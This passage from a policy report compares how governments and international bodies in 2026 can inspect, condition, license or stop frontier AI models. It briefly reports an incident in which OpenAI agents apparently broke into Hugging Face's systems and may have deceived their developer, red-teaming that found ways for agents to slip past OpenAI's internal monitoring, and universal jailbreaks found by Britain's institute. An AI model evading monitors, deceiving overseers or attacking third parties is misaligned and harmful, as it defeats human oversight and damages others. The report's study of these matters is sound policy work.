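| Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also in Commerce | Assesses models | No, it advises |
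| Treasury | Helps design the framework and leads on the clearinghouse | No |
| Defense Department | Buys models and can exclude suppliers | Only from its own systems and contracts |

On 4 October, Trump announced another body, a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported that month. Order 14409 predates the force and gives it no role, so any power the force has over companies would have to come from another source. The choice of Clayton fits the administration's pattern of giving security officials the main decisions about frontier models.

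The NSA has meanwhile gone further than the order. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that, at the agency's request, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused research on using AI to break encryption. Anthropic's work has been on hold since October, and Google's largely stopped in November. The NSA is also considering rules that would require security clearances for people doing such sensitive work, limit what commercial users can do and give the agency a first look at important findings. It has shared these proposals with the companies but has not adopted them.

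VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, describes this as in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime". It also takes effect much earlier than the review in Order 14409, which begins when a model is nearly finished. Officials persuaded three competitors to stop a line of research inside their own laboratories, which no published rule in Russia, China or the EU clearly lets a regulator do. The pause covers one narrow field, and the companies had their own reasons to be careful with discoveries that could expose the internet's security. They might be much less willing to pause work that their next model depended on.

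## The United States: state laws, bills in Congress and company decisions

American companies mostly decide for themselves when to train a new model and when to let it work on its successor. California and New York have each passed a law on frontier models, but both laws leave those decisions to companies and mainly require them to publish and follow safety rules. Three proposals in Congress would give more of these decisions to the federal government.

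### What California and New York require

California's *SB 53*, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul approved it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers bring it closer to California's law, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. She signed the final version in March 2026.

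Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law applies to companies that "trained or initiated the training" of a model above its compute threshold, so a company can be covered before its model is finished. Most duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which BillTrack50 describes as having annual revenues over $500 million. A smaller company with an equally powerful model must publish a report when it releases the model but doesn't need a safety framework.

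That report covers basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and describe outsiders' role in them, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two states require identical frameworks and reports, so one set of documents should satisfy both. The laws differ more on incidents and enforcement.

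| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| State's annual public report | From 2027 | From 2028 |
| Who enforces the law | Attorney general | Attorney general and the new office |
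| Penalty per violation | Up to $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The New York amounts come from AlgeriaTech News' *What the RAISE Act Does*, which adds that private individuals cannot sue under the act. The penalties are low for companies of this size. A single California fine would be less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue, while the EU can fine a company up to 3 percent.

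The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. It also lists a loss of control that kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test meant to provoke it.

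The July break-in at Hugging Face caused no known injuries, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if the agents' behaviour met the test for deception, and the company could argue that it did not. A June federal draft would have covered some near misses, because it did not require actual harm, but it left out deception, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

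### A company's own text as the standard

Both laws list the topics a safety framework must cover, but neither sets a level of acceptable risk. The company must explain how it will recognise dangerous capabilities, respond to them, protect its models' weights and handle risks from using the models internally. California can fine a company that breaks its own framework, fails to file a required report or makes materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

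This gives companies a reason to promise little. The attorney general can much more easily enforce a promise to stop training once a model passes a certain test than a promise to consider suitable precautions. A company can also loosen its framework later if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days.

SB 53 lets companies set their own limits, but publishing the frameworks reduces this problem somewhat, because journalists and rival companies can compare them and employees can see whether management follows its own. The law also protects whistleblowers (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53*, 2025). The EU's Code of Practice lets companies set their own limits too, but the Commission can also rely on the AI Act's general duty to reduce systemic risk, while California's attorney general has no such duty to rely on.

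State lawmakers chose this approach partly because a stronger California bill, SB 1047, had failed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the controversy over the bill helped shift later state bills towards transparency and away from liability.

New York's version could become stricter over time. Its new office can write regulations, and large developers will have to fund the office and file disclosure statements with it, according to the encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. California's reports go to an agency that mostly handles disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires.

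### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. The reasons, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), were to improve the security of the company's weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. No safety incident prompted the decision. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

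The effect on AI progress may be much smaller than six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated that the pause in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue in the meantime. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect.

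Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones. Lifland expects this to matter more, estimating that if the company kept it up while AI increasingly automated AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both estimates rely on the AI Futures Project's model, so they are not independent.

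Gould and Bostock explain that even a 60-day wait gains only about four months because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the one they are waiting for. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) regards the 14-day promise as hopelessly inadequate.

No regulator required either measure, and Anthropic could drop both. If the company wrote the 14-day wait into its published framework, California could fine it for breaking that promise. The state has much less to enforce when the wait is only an experiment described in an essay. Anthropic says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that it hopes to formalise these steps over time.

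### Outside assessors in the laboratories

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let outsiders watch some of their internal work. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and fewer rights to publish.

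OpenAI followed in November by making agreements with METR and three other organisations that study or test AI models: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

In an earlier investigation with such access, two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR reported that they had found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that when the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most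 capable models.

These arrangements let assessors see inside a model, but only by contract. The companies choose their assessors, and an assessor who finds something alarming can write about it but can't stop the work. Redactions can protect legitimate secrets, such as an unpatched security flaw, but readers have to trust the assessor to object if a company redacts a result because it is embarrassing.

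*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the administration's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Congress has not passed a law that would let the force punish companies that miss the deadline.

### Three federal proposals

All three proposals in Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act revises a July bill. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The SAFE AI Act, by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, is still a discussion draft.

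| Power | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| See inside a model | Independent organisations test it | Independent organisations test it | Government evaluators work inside the company |
| Set conditions | No binding federal safety standards | Conditions tied to approval | Government safety standards, including possible limits on the pace of progress |
| Permit | No licence | Approval before release | No licence, but models must meet the standards |
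| Stop | Government can block dangerous models | Government can refuse approval | Commerce secretary can block release and issue emergency orders |

Under all of the proposals, the power to make international commitments for the United States would remain with the president and, for treaties, the Senate. None of the proposals needs to take this power from companies, because they do not have it.

FRONTIER would leave companies the most discretion, because the government could intervene against a dangerous model but would not set binding standards in advance. MONITOR would turn the administration's informal control of releases into a licensing system, so a company would know in advance that it needed approval.

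The SAFE AI draft would intervene earliest, with government evaluators testing a model before the company used it internally. The voluntary review under Executive Order 14409 largely misses that stage. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, could also hold companies to limits on how fast their models improve or on what they put into developing them. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Under the draft, companies would have to "specify" the limits and keep to them, but it is unclear who would choose the numbers. If companies chose them, the limits could have the same weakness as safety frameworks under SB 53.

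The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Hugging Face would presumably count as a third party if another company's agent broke into its systems. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds civil penalties for violations but does not give amounts.

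Timing is the draft's main weakness. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed the law in January 2027, those measures would not apply until the summer of 2028.

The regulator would also need enough skilled staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which examined an earlier blueprint, concluded that a requirement to test models before release is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models. It suggested that, because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new industry of private assessors. That supports SAFE AI's approach over the other two, if Congress pays for the staff.

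Anthropic has called for a legal power to block unsafe releases, and in his November essay Amodei proposed that this power also cover internal training and use. The company's lobbying has been more cautious. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. Amodei's later essay goes further, but legislators may give more weight to the draft Anthropic showed them.

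SAFE AI is the only one of the three bills with a Republican sponsor, Maloy of Utah. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the first FRONTIER Act, has not joined the revised version.

### Federal attempts to override state law

For much of 2025 and 2026, the federal government put more effort into limiting state AI laws than into passing its own. An attempt in Congress to suspend state laws failed in 2025, and Republican lawmakers tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). President Trump then signed an executive order against state AI regulation, days before Hochul approved the RAISE Act.

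The administration can influence whether a state passes a law, although a president cannot repeal one. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a frontier AI bill in 2026, and it failed in the state senate after the administration sent a letter opposing it. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia later unseated a state senator.

In June, Obernolte and Trahan proposed the Great American AI Act, a federal framework that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought its sweeping override would make it do more harm than good. The July version of the FRONTIER Act was narrower and would have overridden only new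 state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models (Foundation for American Innovation, *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*).

None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws, which matters because states can sometimes legislate when Congress can't agree. On 7 December, California lawmakers introduced bills for a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and for emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). If the moratorium passed, California could stop development, which it cannot do under SB 53.

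The case for a single federal law is that companies would otherwise have to follow different rules for the same model. California and New York have largely avoided this by copying each other's definitions and documents, although their deadlines for reporting incidents still differ. New York's office can also accept federal rules for incident reporting in place of its own.

### Lawsuits by California and nonprofits

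Two lawsuits could restrain developers without a new AI law. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. On 12 November, nonprofits including Public Citizen had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal.

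The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Their case looks harder to win than the state's. Under California's unfair competition law, private plaintiffs normally have to show that they lost money or property, and a court may hesitate to halt a whole industry's research over harm that has not yet happened. California is suing over a specific attack and does not have to show such a loss.

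A court order would be a strong form of the power to stop, because a company that defied it could be held in contempt. But litigation often takes years, and judges have no technical staff to decide which experiments are too dangerous.

### Whether companies can restrain themselves

Part of the argument for company discretion is that developers know their models better than any official does and can act on test results sooner than a regulator could. Anthropic, for example, could postpone its training run without waiting for a hearing or a new rule.

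Amodei also believes that good practice spreads through what Anthropic calls a "race to the top". When recruits tell rival companies that they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, the rivals become more interested in it. The effect is plausible for practices that are easy to adopt or help with hiring. It probably weakens when a practice makes a company lose its lead, as a long delay does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Anthropic pushes its rivals to build superintelligence sooner by competing for first place.

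Many people inside the companies doubt that any one company can slow down alone. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement by AI company staff that now has 1,386 signatories, says that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. In September, Amodei warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom.

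Critics outside the companies are firmer that AI companies should not regulate themselves. ARI (2026), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, joined other organisations in asking the Senate to let government, not companies, set binding safety standards. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, points to social media as a case where Congress failed by leaving companies to regulate themselves. Lifland expects decisions about which models to block to be difficult and disputed, but would still rather have officials make them than trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

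The critics have the better case on who should make the final decision. Expertise and speed are good reasons to let a company design tests and act first in an emergency. But a company that holds back a model takes most of the loss itself, while its competitors gain customers and everyone benefits from the added safety. A federal rule that applied to all American developers would largely remove that disadvantage. It would not bind Chinese developers, and Amodei puts the American lead over them at 6 to 12 months at most. If the US government ordered a much longer delay, it would lose that lead unless it reached an agreement with China.

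## The United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan and India

Decisions in Washington and Beijing about when companies may release or export a model also affect what people in London, Seoul, Tokyo and Delhi can use. The British government tests frontier models but cannot act on the results. South Korea has a binding law with very small fines, Japan has a law with no penalties, and India relies on guidelines and an older power to block websites. For a model that a company trained abroad, their powers in December 2026 are roughly these:

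| Power | United Kingdom | South Korea | Japan | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See inside | If the company agrees | Can demand safety results and inspect | Can ask for cooperation | If the company agrees |
| Set conditions | None specific to frontier models | Safety duties for high-compute models | Guidelines | Guidelines |
| Permit | No | No | No | No |
| Stop | No power over release | Can suspend the service in Korea | Can only advise | Can block public access on security grounds |
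| Commit the country abroad | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All four governments can sign a treaty, but only South Korea already has a law it could use to impose the treaty's safety duties on a foreign developer.

### How Britain tests models

Rishi Sunak's government founded the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the government gave two reasons for testing models itself: developers' safety research followed no common standard, and some national security tests require secret knowledge that only governments have. The institute now has more than 100 technical specialists, according to the AI minister's October statement to Parliament (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*).

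A company that agrees to a test gives the institute access to its model before launch. The staff examine whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, how well it acts on its own, and whether they can get around its safeguards. They report their findings to the company, which decides what to change.

In autumn 2024 the institute and its American counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The British testers could routinely get around its safeguards. Anthropic still released the model. Other companies' models had similar weaknesses.

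In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute reported finding a "universal jailbreak", a technique that works across many kinds of harmful request, for every system it had tested. But these jailbreaks were becoming harder to find. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to find one for one model, and more than seven hours for another released six months later. This suggests companies can strengthen their safeguards without a legal order, although it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the institute's advice.

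In its latest warning, a letter of 29 November 2026 to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, the institute wrote that AI companies are using AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this speeds up development. It believed, with great uncertainty, that capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Burnham read the passage to a parliamentary committee the next day (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). His proposals included having independent experts check how developers manage risks, possibly from inside the laboratories. For now, he has asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluations (Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

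Members of Parliament had already criticised this reliance on goodwill. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in British rules, including no legal right to examine models, no compulsory incident reports and no power to halt deployment. The committee wants to protect the voluntary arrangement, but points out that it doesn't guarantee action when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

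Voluntary testing let the institute start work without waiting for a law, and companies may share more with scientists who cannot fine them. But it is weakest when a company expects a bad result, because the company then has the most reason to delay or refuse access.

### The law Britain promised

In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary after the election, had said that Labour would legally require companies to share test information, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*. The government has not introduced a bill to do this.

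In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the AI Security Institute would get binding regulatory functions. The minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's plans for new laws, contained no AI bill (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*), but it did include powers to set up sandboxes for new products (DLA Piper, 2026, *The King's Speech 2026*).

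By autumn, ministers sounded more willing to legislate. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), AI minister Kanishka Narayan told companies not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control, and promised to legislate "wherever necessary". A week later the government proposed an AI amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is mainly meant to protect services such as hospitals and power companies. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment is meant to help officials find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, and that the details will follow in secondary legislation.

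The amendment may reach much further than that. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that if an energy company used a model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier, wherever the developer was based. Ministers could then inspect the developer, require tests and impose sanctions. If that reading is right, Britain would gain its first legal power to inspect a foreign frontier model. The bill had not passed as of 30 November.

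Other parts of the bill would let ministers restrict who uses a model. They could direct essential services and data centres to act against an imminent threat to national security (UK government, *Power to direct regulated entities*). Under amendments from August, they could also order companies in critical sectors to stop using a particular supplier, without publicly naming it (Martin, 2026, *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*). A minister could make a power company drop a model, but the model's developer could still offer it to everyone else.

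### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It covers "high-impact" AI in sensitive fields, transparency for generative AI, and the safety of "high-performance" AI. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) describes Korea as the first country to set safety requirements for frontier systems. This is true only of individual countries, since the EU's duties began five months earlier.

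Article 32 sets out the duties for high-performance systems. The Ministry of Science and ICT set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training compute, the same figure as in California's law and China's draft export list, and added risk-based criteria. Developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, manage incidents and send the ministry their results, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. That summary describes the draft rules, but the ministry later said it would adopt the draft decree largely unchanged (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*).

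South Korea's AI Basic Act covers foreign companies whose systems may affect users in Korea. But according to ZwillGen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, the law defines a developer as an entity that develops *and provides* AI. A laboratory in California that uses a model only internally would probably have no duties in Korea, even if the model were far above the threshold.

A foreign company without a Korean address must appoint a local representative if it meets any one of these tests, which the US International Trade Administration lists:

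- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year
- an average of at least one million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the year

OpenAI and Google must each appoint a local representative in South Korea, according to The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*. The representative is legally responsible for answering the government's questions and handling safety reports. Officials can therefore hold someone in Korea responsible, although the model's weights and the engineers who understand them stay abroad.

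The ministry can inspect companies and suspend a service that threatens safety. The maximum fine is only 30 million won (about $21,000), or 0.003 percent of the annual revenue in the first test above, so a large company has much more to fear from losing its Korean users. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists the reasons for a fine: failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a representative, refusing an inspection or disobeying a corrective order. A company that neglects its safety duties would apparently pay nothing until it disobeyed such an order.

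The ministry's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* announced a grace period of at least a year for fines. The ministry is also postponing investigations during 2026, except in exceptional cases. IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes official documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". Companies must still obey the law, and fines could begin in early 2027 if the ministry doesn't extend the grace period.

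### Japan's promotion law

Japan's parliament passed its Act on the Promotion of Research and Development and Utilization of AI-Related Technologies in May 2025, and the law took full effect that September. Its main purpose is to get more Japanese organisations to develop and use AI. It created an AI Strategy Headquarters, made up of the whole cabinet under the prime minister, to draft a national plan. The law sets no compute threshold and has no separate category for frontier models.

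Article 7 requires businesses to cooperate with the government's AI measures, but a company that refuses faces no penalty. Under Article 16, the government studies cases where improper use of AI has harmed people's rights, and can respond with guidance, advice and information. While parliament was considering the bill, the government said it could publish a company's name in serious cases.

In October 2025, Japan's Cabinet Office asked OpenAI not to infringe copyright after users of its video generator, Sora 2, made clips resembling famous anime characters. The AI promotion law did not let officials do more than ask, though rights holders could still sue under copyright law.

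Requests can work well in Japan, where companies reportedly take ministry guidance seriously. OpenAI and Anthropic have offices and customers in Tokyo, so they could lose business from bad publicity there. A foreign developer that only publishes weights online has much less to lose. Publicity also depends on officials finding out about a problem, and the law doesn't require companies to report incidents. Japan's AI safety institute publishes testing guides but has no legal power to demand access to a model.

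### India's governance guidelines

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published the India AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025. Their drafters concluded that India did not need a separate AI law for the time being, because existing laws on information technology, data and consumers could deal with many of the harms. They recommended voluntary safeguards and a national database of AI incidents, and gave roles to these bodies:

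- **AI Governance Group.** It coordinates policy across ministries and regulators.
- **Technology and Policy Expert Committee.** It advises the group.
- **AI Safety Institute.** It does research, develops tests and helps draft standards.
- **Sector regulators.** Existing authorities, such as the Reserve Bank of India for banks, apply the law in their own fields.

Guidelines cannot give any of these bodies new legal powers, so the institute depends on companies' consent, as its British counterpart does. A regulator can do more within its own field. The Reserve Bank, for example, could restrict how banks use a foreign model, but it has no authority over the laboratory that trained the model.

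India briefly tried to require permission for some models. In March 2024 the ministry told online platforms to get the government's explicit approval before offering under-tested or unreliable AI models to Indian users. Start-ups objected, and the ministry dropped the requirement two weeks later.

The Indian government's strongest power is section 69A of the Information Technology Act of 2000, which lets it block public access to online content on grounds such as national security and public order. It used this section to block TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps in 2020, and could presumably block a foreign chatbot the same way. Blocking would work poorly against an open-weight model that people in India had already downloaded.

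### When access depends on Washington

In June 2026, an American directive aimed at foreign users led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. None of the five powers would have kept the models running. These powers let a government restrain a developer, but a hospital or bank that relies on a foreign model also needs to know that the model will stay available.

In *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, Bracy quotes Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, who complained that researchers, companies and hospitals had lost a model they were studying, testing or piloting. The practical damage was probably small because the models had been out for only three days, but a shutdown after years of daily use would be much worse.

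Four days after the directive, British MPs voted 255 to 77 against requiring the government to publish a strategy on reliance on foreign technology, according to *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (Vaz, 2026).

The AI Security Institute has the same dependence, because American export controls apply to foreign testers too. In October, Narayan told Parliament that the government had worked with the laboratories and the US government to "retain" the institute's access to models before release, and that the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The British government had to negotiate for that access, and British law does not require the companies or the US government to continue it.

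Stricter domestic rules could worsen access to new models. Smith cites Centre for the Governance of AI research finding that companies delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11 percent in the EU. The difference is modest, and companies may also hold back products for commercial reasons. Still, a government that wants the newest models quickly has a reason to limit its demands on companies.

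Chinese open-weight models offer one way to depend less on Washington. In Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment called them an attractive back-up for some uses, but said that no other country is close to the United States in building data centres or producing chips. A hospital that ran such a model on its own computers could keep using it whatever either superpower decided, but it would have to find out about and deal with any dangerous flaw itself.

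## What international bodies are allowed to do

A country that depends on foreign models has reason to want an international body with power over the companies that build them. Several international bodies and forums now deal with AI, but none can send inspectors into a data centre, order anyone to shut down a model, or require a company to hand over information.

| Body | Founding text | Members | Nearest thing to one of the five powers |
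|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | General Assembly resolution, 2025 | 40 experts | None |
| UN Global Dialogue | The same resolution | Open to all 193 UN members | None |
| Council of Europe convention | Treaty, 2024 | States that ratify it, and the EU if it does | Commits governments to protect human rights |
| Network of AI institutes | Statement of intent, Seoul, 2024 | Nine countries and the EU at launch | Shares methods for examining models |
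| AI summits | None | Differ from summit to summit | Companies set conditions for themselves |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Agreement, 2026 | 38 founding members | Commits members to cooperate |

### The UN's panel and Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325, which created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both deal only with non-military AI.

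The panel's 40 members serve for three years and assess existing research. The panel cannot demand a worrying test result that a company has kept to itself. Its preliminary report, published in July 2026, describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence before they act but may be too late if they wait until the evidence is clear. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, said that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

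The panel made no policy recommendations because its co-chairs thought these would politicise its work (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). Tony Oweke, a former AI negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments want assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. The panel's caution may protect its credibility, but it leaves governments to decide for themselves how to act on the evidence.

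The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The Dialogue's mandate, quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, is to discuss international cooperation and share best practices, so its main product was a summary by the two co-chairs. The summary records calls for more computing power, data and skills in developing countries, and for the protection of human rights and children.

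Governments disagreed about the basics. EJIL:Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) found that the EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance grounded in human rights law, while the joint statement of the Group of 77 (a bloc of developing countries) and China did not mention human rights. It also found that the statements contained very little about a forum that could keep AI development from threatening peace or security. The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, the last session under its current mandate.

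### A treaty with room for national security

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU were among the ten that signed that day, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. To be bound by the convention's duties, a signatory must also ratify it, and the convention takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. In June 2025 the European Commission proposed that the EU ratify it, in its *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) and the accompanying draft.

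The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (Council of Europe, 2024) requires governments to make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each government can choose between applying the convention's principles and taking "other appropriate measures".

Three exceptions keep most frontier development out of reach:

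- A government need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, although these must still comply with international law.
- National defence is outside the convention altogether.
- So is research on systems that nobody can use yet, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The research exception resembles the one in the EU's AI Act, and a company's internal use of an unreleased model could raise the same dispute under both.

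Under the convention, each government must set up an independent oversight body and report regularly to a conference of the parties. The conference can discuss a weak report, but it cannot send anyone to check it. Governments must also consider whether certain uses of AI call for a moratorium or ban. This duty is the closest the convention comes to a power to stop a use of AI, and a government can meet it by considering a ban and deciding against it.

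### Institutes that test together

The national AI safety and security institutes have the technical staff that the UN bodies lack. Governments agreed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to link the institutes, and the network first met in San Francisco that November. Its initial members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

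The members compare testing methods and run joint exercises. In the first exercise, they tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for general knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages. They did not need Meta's permission because Llama is an open-weight model, but most of them would need the company's consent to test a closed model.

The network therefore has no powers of its own, but it can make national powers more useful. If the institutes agree on how to measure a model's ability to help with a cyberattack, officials in Brussels, who have the authority to act, can more easily rely on a result from London. China does not belong to the network, so its regulators share no such method with the American testers.

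### What companies promised at the summits

The British government started the summit series at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared there that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. Several leading companies also agreed to let governments test their models before release, a promise that Britain's institute still relies on.

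Companies made their strongest promises at the Seoul summit. Sixteen of them, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Zhipu, promised to publish safety frameworks and define which risks they would consider intolerable. If they could not keep a model's risks below those limits, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This covers training as well as release, so it goes further than most national laws. But the companies set the limits themselves, and the summit did not create a body to check whether they kept to them.

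The Seoul promises had more effect once California's law and the EU's Code of Practice adopted the idea of safety frameworks. But neither turned the promise not to develop a dangerous model into a fixed legal limit.

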